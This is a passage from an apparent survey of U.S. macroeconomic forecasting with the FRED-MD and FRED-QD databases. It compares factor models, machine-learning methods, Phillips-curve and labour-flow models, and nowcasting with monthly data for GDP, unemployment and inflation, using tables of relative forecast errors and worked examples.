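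- TabPFN, a large pre-trained model that learned to make predictions from millions of artificial tables.

He also included the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. The table gives RMSEs relative to that of the AR(4). Those for unemployment two quarters ahead are converted from mean squared errors.

| Method | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 2 quarters | GDP, 4 quarters | Unemployment, 1 quarter | Unemployment, 2 quarters |
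|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| LGB+ | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| TabPFN | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

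For GDP one quarter ahead, most methods score about 0.90, including ridge regression, which is linear, so the flexibility of nonlinear methods adds little. Kernel ridge regression is the most accurate at 0.84 but by far the worst for unemployment. None of the gains one quarter ahead is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 51 quarters and one recession. Two quarters ahead, half of the methods do worse than the benchmark.

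The evidence for machine learning is stronger for unemployment. LGB+ lowers the RMSE by a third one quarter ahead, and the random forest's smaller gain is statistically significant. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN reaches about 0.72, compared with 0.87 for LGB+ and 0.89 for the random forest. The LGB+ result comes from the method's developer and falls slightly short of significance at the 5 percent level, so others need to confirm it.

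The factor model's poor results for GDP are hard to reconcile with McCracken and Ng's gains of 5 or 6 percent. The studies differ in the test period, the estimation window and how often the models are re-estimated, and nobody has worked out which difference is responsible. The average absolute errors, which give less weight to extreme quarters, may help explain the discrepancy. One quarter ahead, the factor model's average absolute error is 12 percent above the benchmark's, although the RMSEs are equal. The factor model was therefore less accurate in ordinary quarters but avoided some of the largest errors. This fits the finding that severe recessions shape the factors.

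#### How reliable the gains are

Two methods with similar relative RMSEs can differ greatly in how consistently they beat the benchmark. Goulet Coulombe uses the Sortino ratio, a measure from finance that divides a method's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its losses in the quarters when it does worse. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the random forest and the neural network have relative RMSEs of 0.89 and 0.91, but their Sortino ratios are 4.8 and 0.5. The neural network was much better than the benchmark in some quarters and much worse in others, so it would have been less dependable for a forecaster who had to use it every quarter.

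Hardly any of the short-run gains lasted beyond the pandemic. In the 13 or so quarters that Goulet Coulombe tested afterwards, ridge regression was the only method in the table that still beat the benchmark for GDP one quarter ahead, at 0.95. For unemployment, only TabPFN did, at 0.91. LGB+ rose from 0.67 to 1.39, the random forest from 0.86 to 1.43 and kernel ridge regression from 1.29 to 3.11. The sample is tiny, and the economy was returning to normal after an unprecedented shock. Even so, a forecaster using a method that needs a stable relation between predictors and target would have had no warning from it that the relation had changed.

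In the later GDP results at four quarters, the relative RMSE is only 0.54 for TabPFN and 0.65 for the random forest. But the random forest's average absolute error is just 6 percent below that of the AR(4) benchmark. Most of the difference in RMSE must come from a few very large errors that the AR(4) made, probably because its lags still contained the collapse and rebound of 2020.

#### Other nonlinear models

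Goulet Coulombe also reports results from a related project with Frenette and Klieber that more cleanly compares linear and nonlinear methods on the same FRED-QD predictors. For GDP one quarter ahead in 2007–2019, a Bayesian linear regression had a relative RMSE of 0.89. Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, had 0.86. A neural network designed to forecast volatility as well as the average had 0.83. For unemployment, the linear regression did better than the trees, with 0.75 against 0.87. Much of the apparent machine-learning gain over the AR benchmark therefore comes from the additional predictors, which a linear model with enough shrinkage can also use.

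The relationship between the factors and the series can also be nonlinear. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear transition equation of an ordinary dynamic factor model but lets each series depend on the factors through an unknown function. The same drop in the activity factor can then have a small effect on a series in normal times and a large one in a slump. The paper uses 105 series from FRED-QD to forecast GDP, payroll employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate for 1992 to 2023.

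The comparison uses the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution, not only its centre. The score is lower when the distribution puts more probability close to the actual outcome. Compared with a linear model with four factors, the best nonlinear version improved the score for GDP one quarter ahead by about 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. It did not improve the forecasts of payrolls. The nonlinear models did better one and two years ahead, where a version with only two factors was among the most accurate.

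Chernis and colleagues then reran the test, ending it first before the pandemic and then before the financial crisis. The flexible models' advantage for the four targets together shrank each time. Up to 2007, the linear model was hard to beat one quarter or one year ahead. Flexible models seem to help mainly in exceptional periods, which have the fewest earlier examples to learn from.

### Jobless claims, vacancies and labour-market flows

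General-purpose factors can easily miss predictors specific to the unemployment rate. Weekly data on new claims for unemployment benefits show how many people are losing their jobs. Yet claims are among the ten FRED-MD series that the eight factors explain least, according to McCracken and Ng. Monthly growth in claims is erratic and has little in common with the other series, so a forecast based on those factors makes almost no use of it. In FRED-QD, the help-wanted index, a measure of job vacancies, is most closely associated with factor 5, which is in the best model for unemployment one quarter ahead but not in the best model for four quarters ahead. None of these tests isolates the contribution of claims or vacancies.

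Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, start from the arithmetic of the labour market instead. Unemployment changes because some people become unemployed and others leave unemployment. Let s be the monthly rate at which people enter it and f the rate at which they leave. If both stay constant, the unemployment rate moves towards

u* = s / (s + f)

and after n months it is

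uₜ₊ₙ = u* + (uₜ − u*) e^(−(s + f)n)

Suppose unemployment is 5.0 percent, s is 0.02 and f is 0.30. Then u* is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25 percent. Unemployment will be 5.3 percent after one month and 5.8 percent after three, even if the flows get no worse. An autoregression based only on a steady 5.0 percent rate would miss most of this rise. The rate closes over 60 percent of the gap to u* within a quarter because American flows are large relative to the number of unemployed.

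The flows also change, so Barnichon and Nekarda forecast them with a small VAR that includes vacancies and initial claims. Claims help to predict the inflow because they record layoffs, and vacancies help to predict the outflow because people find work faster when more jobs are open. The formula then converts the predicted flows into an unemployment rate.

A FRED-MD user can approximate the flows into and out of unemployment, since the file has the labour force, employment and the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks. If 7.0 million people were unemployed last month and 7.1 million are this month, 2.3 million of them for less than five weeks, then 4.8 million of last month's unemployed are still unemployed. About 31 percent of last month's unemployed have left unemployment, and 2.3 million people have entered it. The calculation leaves out people who lose a job and find another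 between two surveys.

Barnichon and Nekarda tested their model in real time, so their evidence is stronger in this respect than the results on revised data. The model's near-term RMSE was about 30 percent below that of the next-best forecast in a comparison that included the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Federal Reserve staff's projections. It did especially well around recessions and turning points, when the flows change before the unemployment rate does. Combining the model with the survey produced an RMSE about 35 percent lower than the survey's alone for the current quarter and 15 percent lower for the next. The advantage fades at longer horizons because current flows soon stop being a guide to future layoffs and hiring.

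## Tests on revised data: predictors of inflation

Data on economic activity improve forecasts of unemployment and, to a lesser extent, GDP, but they improve forecasts of inflation much less. Since the mid-1980s, forecasters have often done as well by assuming that inflation would stay where it was as by using these data.

### The Phillips curve and the random walk

Economists traditionally forecast inflation from the state of the labour market, using a relation known as the Phillips curve. A simple version is

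πₜ₊₁ − πₜ = −β(uₜ − u*) + εₜ₊₁

where πₜ is inflation over the past year, πₜ₊₁ is inflation over the next year, uₜ is the unemployment rate, and u* is the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The coefficient β measures how strongly inflation responds. If β is 0.5, u* is 5 percent and unemployment is 3 percent, the equation predicts that inflation will rise by one percentage point.

If β is zero, the forecast of inflation over the next year is inflation over the past year. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) found that several Phillips-curve models were no more accurate than this random-walk forecast for 1984–1999.

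Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, explained the change by splitting inflation into a trend and a temporary part:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The trend τₜ follows a random walk and ηₜ disappears after one quarter, so the best forecast is the current estimate of the trend. The trend moved a lot in the 1970s and much less after the mid-1980s, when a larger share of each quarter's movement in inflation was temporary.

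The variance of the trend's shocks relative to that of the temporary shocks determines how much a forecaster should react to new data. An inflation figure one point above the forecast should raise the next forecast by 0.73 points if the trend's shocks have twice the variance of the temporary ones, but by only 0.27 points if they have a tenth of the variance. Stock and Watson let both variances drift over time, which economists call stochastic volatility.

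Every method's forecast errors therefore shrank, but inflation also had less predictable movement for an indicator to capture. Monetary policy may be part of the reason. If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up prices, the data will show little relation between unemployment and inflation, even though one exists. According to Beck and Wolf (2026), both the random walk and the Stock–Watson model are notoriously hard to beat.

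### The activity factor before and after 1990

McCracken and Ng tested a broad Phillips curve by adding FRED-MD's activity factor to autoregressions for inflation in the CPI and the core CPI, which excludes food and energy. They used the same monthly test as for production and employment, forecasting average inflation over the next 1, 6 or 12 months. The table shows the RMSEs of the forecasts that include the factor, relative to those of the autoregression alone.

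| Forecast period | Months ahead | CPI | Core CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2014 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1970–2014 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1970–2014 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1990–2014 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1990–2014 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| 1990–2014 | 12 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 2008–2014 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 2008–2014 | 6 | 1.14 | 1.85 |
| 2008–2014 | 12 | 1.17 | 1.91 |

Over the whole period, 1970–2014, the gains are small but statistically significant, except for the CPI six months ahead. In both later periods the factor makes every forecast worse, so the gains over the whole period must come from the 1970s and 1980s.

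The results for core inflation look very poor, partly because the benchmark, an autoregression, forecasts it so accurately. For 12-month forecasts in 2008–2014, the autoregression's RMSE was 0.6 percentage points for the core CPI and 3.2 for the CPI. Adding the activity factor raised each by between 0.5 and 0.6 points, which nearly doubled the error for core inflation.

The long estimation sample, which starts in 1960, probably contributed. It includes decades when inflation fell sharply after recessions, so the equation would have predicted a large fall after the collapse of 2008–09. Core inflation did decline, but by much less than in the early 1980s. Adding the spread factor hardly changed the CPI forecasts and raised the errors for core inflation in 2008–2014 by another 12 to 27 percent.

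### Forecasting inflation or its change

In their monthly test, McCracken and Ng forecast the change in inflation from its latest value. This follows code 6, the databases' recommended code for most price indexes, which assumes that inflation has no stable average to return to, whereas code 5 assumes that it has one.

The difference can be large after a jump. Suppose inflation rises from 3 to 5 percent in one quarter, and its long-run average is 2.5 percent. The first model below uses the level of inflation and the second uses its change, with invented coefficients:

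πₜ₊₁ = 1.0 + 0.6πₜ

Δπₜ₊₁ = −0.3Δπₜ

| Quarters ahead | Level model | Change model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

For the full year, the level model predicts inflation of 3.3 percent and the change model predicts 4.5 percent. The level model would do better after a brief jump in energy prices, and the change model would do better if inflation lasted, as it did in the 1970s.

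Differencing a series that is already stationary is called over-differencing, and it discards information about the series' average. Suppose inflation varies randomly around a constant 2 percent, so the best forecast is always 2 percent. A model of the change in inflation with four lags can only forecast a weighted average of the last five inflation rates, with weights that add up to one. Even with the best weights, its RMSE is about 10 percent higher than that of the constant forecast. With no lags, the model repeats the latest figure, and its RMSE is 41 percent higher.

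#### The FRED-QD results for prices

The quarterly factor test shows how much this matters. McCracken and Ng ran each model with both the standard codes and codes from a statistical test, which mostly gave prices code 5. The errors below are for the price level one or four quarters ahead, in 1985–2018.

| Price index and horizon | Benchmark's RMSE | Best relative RMSE | Codes in best model | Standard-code models significantly better than benchmark, of 127 | Tested-code models significantly better, of 128 |
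|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, one quarter | 0.51% | 0.97 | Tested | 34 | 23 |
| PCE, one quarter | 0.36% | 0.97 | Tested | 34 | 19 |
| GDP deflator, one quarter | 0.19% | 0.95 | Tested | 38 | 35 |
| Producer prices, one quarter | 2.03% | 0.91 | Tested | 16 | 128 |
| CPI, four quarters | 1.52% | 0.90 | Tested | 26 | 84 |
| PCE, four quarters | 1.14% | 0.96 | Tested | 11 | 36 |
| GDP deflator, four quarters | 0.66% | 0.94 | Standard | 19 | 23 |
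| Producer prices, four quarters | 6.87% | 0.77 | Tested | 63 | 128 |

The best of the 254 factor models predicts CPI inflation one quarter ahead only slightly better than the benchmark, lowering the typical error from about 2.05 percentage points at an annual rate to 1.99. Four quarters ahead, the error falls from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

The large gains for producer prices come mostly from changing the code rather than from the factors. All 128 tested-code models beat the benchmark, including a plain autoregression with no factors.

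McCracken and Ng conclude that the standard codes probably over-difference prices, because 61 of the 80 most accurate models for the four indexes use the tested codes. But 20 of those 61 are for producer prices. For consumer prices and the deflator one quarter ahead, more models beat the benchmark with the standard codes than with the tested codes. The evidence is strong for producer prices and for the CPI a year ahead, but fairly weak for the deflator. The statistical test is not decisive either, since a version that chooses its lags differently still assigns code 6 to the typical price index.

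But other work also supports treating inflation as stationary. McCracken and Ng cite two machine-learning studies that forecast inflation better that way. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber also override code 6 in FRED-QD and enter prices as inflation rates. Anyone forecasting inflation should at least try both codes, because the choice can matter more than which factors to include.

The deflator result is also relevant to the Phillips curve, because the best model one quarter ahead contains only the activity factor, which a forecaster could easily have chosen in advance. This seems to contradict the monthly results after 1990. But the two tests use different price indexes and codes, and the quarterly test's rolling window could let the coefficients adjust sooner to a weaker relation between activity and prices.

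### Random forests

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, challenged the view that simple benchmarks are almost unbeatable. Using only revised data, they forecast monthly inflation 1 to 12 months ahead from FRED-MD, with more than 500 predictors including lags. They compared their forecasts with those of a random walk, an autoregression and the Stock–Watson model over 1990–2000 and 2001–2015.

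Medeiros and colleagues found that machine-learning methods with many predictors were consistently more accurate than the benchmarks, and that the random forest was the most accurate. The published version (2021) reports reductions in mean squared error of up to 30 percent, equivalent to about 16 percent in RMSE.

One tree in a random forest might first separate months with low unemployment from the rest, then divide the low-unemployment months by how fast energy prices were rising. The tree's forecast is the average inflation that followed similar months. Low unemployment can therefore matter in some conditions and not in others, which a linear Phillips curve doesn't allow. Medeiros and his co-authors attribute the forest's success both to such nonlinear relations and to how it selects variables.

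In the published version, the random forest relied most on detailed price indexes, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. Ridge regression relied more on past inflation, other prices and employment, a combination close to a traditional Phillips curve. These rankings describe what each method used, so they don't establish how much accuracy it would lose without a given group of series.

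How impressive such gains are depends on which random walk is the benchmark. For single months, a random walk that repeats the latest month's inflation is much easier to beat than Atkeson and Ohanian's average over a year. If monthly inflation varied randomly around a constant, repeating the latest month would give an RMSE 41 percent above the lowest possible, compared with 4 percent for the past year's average. Gains over the autoregression and the Stock–Watson model are better evidence.

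#### The inflation of 2021–2023

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, confirmed the original results, added more methods and extended the test to October 2022. Several of the other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. In 2020–2022 the random forest did poorly, while a stochastic volatility model and some gradient boosting methods did better.

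One possible reason is that a tree can only forecast averages of past outcomes. If inflation never reached 8 percent in the estimation sample, the tree cannot forecast 8 percent, whatever the values of the predictors. A model with a drifting trend does not have this limit and can follow inflation upwards, although with a delay.

Goulet Coulombe's FRED-QD test of GDP and unemployment forecasts also covers quarterly CPI inflation. He reports the results for 2007–2019 separately from those since 2021. The table again shows RMSEs relative to an AR(4).

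| Method | 1 quarter, 2007–2019 | 1 quarter, since 2021 | 4 quarters, 2007–2019 | 4 quarters, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| Ridge regression | 1.05 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Kernel ridge | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| LGB+ | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Hemisphere neural network | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
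| TabPFN | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Before the pandemic, the random forest beat the benchmark by 4 percent one quarter ahead and 10 percent four quarters ahead. Since 2021 it has been about 20 percent worse at both horizons. The professional forecasters went from first to last in forecasting one quarter ahead.

The benchmark became harder to beat. Goulet Coulombe points out that its long estimation sample includes the 1970s, so it predicts that high inflation will persist, as it did for much of 2021–22. The 1970s data helped here, although they probably made McCracken and Ng's activity-factor forecasts less accurate after 2008.

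Kernel ridge regression predicted inflation best at both horizons since 2021. This is weak evidence because it covers fewer than 20 quarters, and the same method was by far the worst at predicting unemployment one quarter ahead in the recent period.

Goulet Coulombe's hemisphere neural network is more informative about the Phillips curve. It estimates the separate effects of long-run expectations, short-run expectations, economic slack and commodity prices on inflation. Among the methods in the table, only this network and LGB+ were at least 10 percent better than the benchmark one quarter ahead before the pandemic and not much worse than it afterwards. The traditional Phillips curve variables may therefore still be useful if the equation is flexible enough. But the network's year-ahead forecasts since 2021 were poor, and other researchers need to confirm the short-run result.

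Newer methods can supplement econometric models rather than replace them. *Deep-π\** (2026), a paper on estimating trend inflation, describes a recent comparison on FRED-MD in which a hybrid of the two gave the most accurate forecasts. In the hybrid, a Bayesian VAR made the first forecast, and a large pre-trained time-series model then predicted the VAR's errors.

### Oil, wages, housing and surveys

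Food and energy prices largely drive month-to-month movements in headline inflation, while core inflation, which excludes them, moves slowly. In McCracken and Ng's monthly test for 1990–2014, the autoregression's RMSE one month ahead was 3.2 percentage points for the CPI and 1.1 for the core CPI, both at annual rates. An indicator that helps forecast one measure may not help forecast the other.

The price factor from the standard FRED-QD codes mainly reflects changes in inflation for goods and transportation, and none of the ten series most closely tied to it is a core index. With the tested codes, the price factor explains 15 percent of the total variation, up from 7 percent, and 79 percent of the variation in core CPI inflation. Over-differencing seems to remove much of the slow common movement that a forecaster of core inflation needs.

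**Oil and producer prices.** With the tested codes, the fourth FRED-QD factor follows producer prices, especially energy. The best model for the CPI one quarter ahead includes this factor, but the model without it has the same relative RMSE to two decimals. Past oil prices thus seem to add little to a forecast of next quarter's CPI. Oil and gasoline prices are much more useful for estimating the current quarter's CPI, because they are available before the CPI is published. The Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast, covered later, uses them this way.

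**Wages.** FRED-MD has only three hourly earnings series, covering goods-producing industries, construction and manufacturing. Most Americans work in services, where labour is a large part of costs, so FRED-MD is poorly suited to testing whether wages predict core inflation. FRED-QD has broader measures of labour costs, but none of the factor tests isolates their effect.

Shelter makes up about a third of the CPI and an even larger share of the core index. But all ten housing series in FRED-MD are building permits and housing starts, which measure construction rather than rents. FRED-QD adds three house-price indexes. The random forest may therefore be using housing data as an indicator of the wider economy rather than of the cost of shelter.

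**Survey expectations.** Neither database includes survey forecasts of inflation, although both have an index of consumer sentiment. This was a serious omission before the pandemic, when professional forecasters had the lowest RMSE at all three horizons in Goulet Coulombe's comparison, including 0.76 at two quarters ahead. The forecasters can use judgement and information from outside FRED-QD, so their record doesn't measure how much a survey would improve a model. Their accuracy still makes the survey an obvious series to add by hand, with a weight that can fall when its errors grow, as they did after 2021.

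## Tests on revised data: the value of months within the quarter

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much the monthly figures from within a quarter help in predicting unemployment and consumer prices, but measuring their value for GDP requires forecasting tests.

### Unemployment and consumer prices

Suppose the monthly unemployment rate follows a random walk, so it changes each month by an unpredictable shock with a standard deviation of s. If u₀ is the rate in the last month of the previous quarter, the rates in the current quarter are u₀ + e₁, u₀ + e₁ + e₂ and u₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where the e's are the shocks. The quarterly average is

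u₀ + e₁ + ⅔e₂ + ⅓e₃

The best forecast is u₀. Its error has a variance of (1 + 4/9 + 1/9)s², or 14/9 s², so the RMSE is 1.25s. The first month's figure removes e₁ from the error, which lowers the variance to 5/9 s² and the RMSE to 0.75s. After the second month only ⅓e₃ remains, and the RMSE is 0.33s.

A forecaster with nothing but past quarterly averages starts from a worse position. The change from one average to the next puts weights of ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔ and ⅓ on five monthly shocks, so its variance is 19/9 s². Repeating last quarter's average therefore gives an RMSE of 1.45s. Consecutive changes share two shocks and have a covariance of 4/9 s², which the forecaster can exploit by writing the change as

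aₜ + θaₜ₋₁

where the a's are unpredictable and have variance σ². Matching the variance and covariance requires (1 + θ²)σ² = 19/9 s² and θσ² = 4/9 s². The solution is θ = 0.22 and σ = 1.42s, so the best possible use of quarterly averages improves on the simple forecast by only 2 percent.

For later quarters the forecast is still the latest monthly rate, but every unknown month before the target quarter adds another s² to the variance:

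| Latest data | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past quarterly averages only | 1.42s | 2.24s | 3.74s |
| Last month of previous quarter | 1.25s | 2.13s | 3.68s |
| First month of current quarter | 0.75s | 1.89s | 3.54s |
| Second month of current quarter | 0.33s | 1.60s | 3.40s |

Two months of data reduce the RMSE by 77 percent for the current quarter, 29 percent for the next and 9 percent for the same quarter a year later.

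These gains are large compared with those from better predictors. In McCracken and Ng's quarterly test, the best factor model lowered the RMSE for next quarter's unemployment from 0.20 to 0.16 percentage points. An RMSE of 0.20 corresponds to an s of about 0.14, which implies that one published month would lower the error to about 0.10 and two months to about 0.05. The comparison is rough because actual changes in unemployment tend to persist, especially in recessions. Still, April's unemployment rate is probably more useful for predicting second-quarter unemployment than 248 series that end in March.

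The current-quarter column also applies to CPI inflation if monthly inflation varies independently around a known average, because the logarithm of the price index is then a random walk with a trend. In 1990–2014, McCracken and Ng's autoregression forecast CPI inflation one month ahead with an RMSE of 3.2 percentage points at an annual rate, or 0.27 percent a month. With that value for s, the RMSE for annualized quarterly inflation is 1.3 points before data for any month of the quarter are published, 0.8 after the first month and 0.4 after the second.

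None of this applies to GDP, which has no official monthly figures. Even all three months of every indicator leave part of GDP growth unexplained. If the nowcast has a correlation of r with GDP growth, regressing growth on the nowcast gives an RMSE of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of growth.

Hecq and colleagues built an index of current GDP growth from seven monthly FRED-MD series, mainly production and employment, using data for 1987–2018. Its correlation with GDP growth, r, was 0.62 with the first month of the quarter, 0.73 with the first two and 0.74 with all three, which leaves 79, 68 and 67 percent of the standard deviation unexplained. For unemployment, the error would have fallen to zero with all three months. Hecq and colleagues chose the settings that maximised the correlation over the same years, so the true minimum error for GDP growth is probably higher.

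### Early data and informative data

The order in which indicators are released affects how useful each one looks. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2005), in *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation*, measured how much each group of releases changed the nowcast and its precision, and separated the effect of timeliness from that of economic content. The Philadelphia Fed's business surveys had a large effect on nowcasts of both real activity and inflation. Their 2008 article applied the method to GDP growth. Timely surveys matter most early in the quarter, when hardly any other data cover it, and hard data such as production matter more later.

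An invented example shows how large the timeliness part can be. Suppose the state of the economy has a variance of 1 before any data come out. A survey measures it with a noise variance of 1, and production measures it with a noise variance of 0.25. For independent measurements, the remaining variance is

1 / (1 + the sum of 1/noise variance)

| Order of release | Variance after first release | Variance after second | Reduction due to survey |
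|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, then production | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Production, then survey | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The survey removes half of the uncertainty if it is released before the production data but only 3 percent if it is released after, even though its quality is the same. Someone who ranked indicators at the end of the quarter would drop the survey, and then lack it at the start of the next quarter, when production data are not yet available.

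FRED-MD lost its purchasing managers' surveys in 2016, and none of the 116 monthly predictors in the largest panel that Hauzenberger and colleagues used is a business survey. Tests on the database therefore probably understate how much a forecaster can learn in the first weeks of a quarter.

### GDP as the months come in

Hauzenberger and his co-authors ran the most detailed test on the two databases. They forecast GDP growth and inflation in the GDP deflator for every quarter from 1990 to mid-2023, using monthly predictors from FRED-MD. They used revised data but cut off each series to match its normal publication delay. They predicted each quarter six times, at the end of each month of the previous quarter and of the quarter itself.

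The table shows two of their best models. One is the Gaussian process, which gives more weight to past quarters that resemble the current one, and the other is a linear regression with shrinkage. Both use Almon weights for the months. The figures are mean absolute errors relative to those of an autoregression with four quarterly lags.

| Prediction for second quarter, end of | Latest month for a typical series | GDP: Gaussian process, 12 predictors | GDP: linear, 116 predictors | Deflator: Gaussian process, 12 predictors | Deflator: linear, 116 predictors |
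|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | December | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| February | January | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| March | February | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| April | March | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| May | April | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| June | May | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

For GDP, the Gaussian process improves most when April's data arrive, which is also when the random-walk error falls most. May's data add little. The linear model has no advantage until the quarter begins but is by far the best by the end of June. Its poor result for May is partly due to 2020, when it extrapolated from April's collapse in production and employment and predicted a much deeper fall in GDP than occurred.

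The deflator results differ more between the models. Data from within the quarter did not improve the Gaussian process, which was already about 9 percent better than the benchmark before the quarter started, but they improved the linear model by about 20 percent. The CPI arithmetic applies only loosely here, because the deflator covers much more than consumer prices.

Hauzenberger and colleagues also estimated the average effect of each modelling choice on the continuous ranked probability score, which is lower for better forecasts. For GDP nowcasts, replacing equal weights on the last twelve months with Almon weights lowered the score by 20 to 29 percent, more than any other choice. A free coefficient on every month lowered it by only 13 to 18 percent. Neither made much difference to predictions of the next quarter. Monthly data therefore help a nowcast mainly if the model can put more weight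 on the latest months.

Whether months need different weights also depends on the indicator. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) introduces a method that gives neighbouring months a common coefficient when the data support it. In simulations where all months in a year had equal effects, the method estimated the coefficients much more accurately than the sparse-group LASSO with smooth curves. When the effects followed smooth curves, standard MIDAS was among the most accurate methods.

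#### Twelve methods on the same data

In *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, Hopp (2022) compared twelve ways of nowcasting GDP growth. He used the 28 indicators on the New York Fed's list, with data from FRED rather than FRED-MD. He also used revised data with artificial publication delays. He deliberately chose three turbulent test periods: 1972–1983, 2005–2010 and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021. The benchmark was an ARMA model, an autoregression that also uses its own past forecast errors.

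The table gives relative RMSEs for the two earlier periods. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the data in time order and retains information from earlier months.

| Method | Test period | First month of quarter | Second month | Third month | Month after quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR | 1972–1983 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR | 2005–2010 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
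| Dynamic factor model | 1972–1983 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic factor model | 2005–2010 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| MIDAS | 1972–1983 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| MIDAS | 2005–2010 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | 1972–1983 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 2005–2010 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The LSTM becomes steadily more accurate in both periods, and MIDAS improves almost as steadily. The dynamic factor model is no more accurate a month after the quarter ends than in the quarter's first month. The Bayesian VAR is very accurate at the last date, but in 2005–2010 it gets worse during the quarter, so more data do not guarantee a better nowcast in a sample of 24 quarters.

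Hopp's treatment of missing data probably affects these patterns. For every method except the factor model, he replaced missing months with the series' average, so a month without data entered the model as an average month. Part of the later improvement may come from actual data replacing these artificial values. The factor model filled its gaps with the Kalman filter and improved least. Hopp also re-estimated the Bayesian VAR as new data came in but fixed the LSTM and most other models at the start of each test period, which further complicates the comparison.

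The LSTM and the Bayesian VAR were the most accurate overall. Hopp wrote the LSTM software himself, so an independent test would be useful. The Bayesian VAR's nowcasts were unstable. In 2005–2010 they moved by an average of 0.30 percentage points of quarterly growth from one month to the next, twice as much as the LSTM's. That is about 1.2 points at an annual rate, which would be awkward for a central bank that has to explain each change.

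#### Three indicators over 25 years

McAlinn's Bayesian synthesis combines separate GDP forecasts with weights that drift over time. He tested it on the 100 quarters from 1991 to 2015, using forecasts based on industrial production, employment, capacity utilization and past GDP. He nowcast each quarter twice, first with none of its monthly data and then with two months of data. The table gives RMSEs, converted from mean squared errors, relative to an autoregression with drifting coefficients.

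| Method | No months of the quarter | Two months |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian synthesis | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MIDAS, average of three indicators | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR, average of three indicators | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| MIDAS, employment only | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| MIDAS, industrial production only | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MIDAS, capacity utilization only | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Two months of data improved the synthesis by about 8 percent and the average of the mixed-frequency VARs by 16 percent. Capacity utilization made MIDAS slightly worse. McAlinn reports that he based some settings of his method on its performance in the testing period, which may overstate its accuracy in this comparison. Any such bias would matter less for the difference between the method's two columns.

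### Large panels and small ones

More predictors did not reliably improve GDP nowcasts. Hauzenberger and his co-authors found that, on average, going from 12 to 23 predictors barely changed the score for GDP nowcasts, and going from 12 to 116 made it 3 to 6 percent worse. The 12-predictor panel already included production, real consumption, unemployment, jobless claims, hours and housing starts.

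The average does not show how the models differed. For GDP at the end of the quarter, the linear model's relative error fell slightly, from 0.68 with 12 predictors to 0.64 with 116. The Gaussian process did as well with 12. Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can partly make up for missing predictors. For the deflator at the same date, the Gaussian process's relative error fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 with the large panel.

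When all 116 series were available, those that moved the GDP predictions were mostly components of industrial production, along with real consumption in the linear model and real manufacturing and trade sales in the Gaussian process. More series mattered for the deflator, including its own past values, weekly hours in manufacturing, inventories, housing starts and permits, and the real money stock. A small panel is therefore easier to justify for GDP than for inflation.

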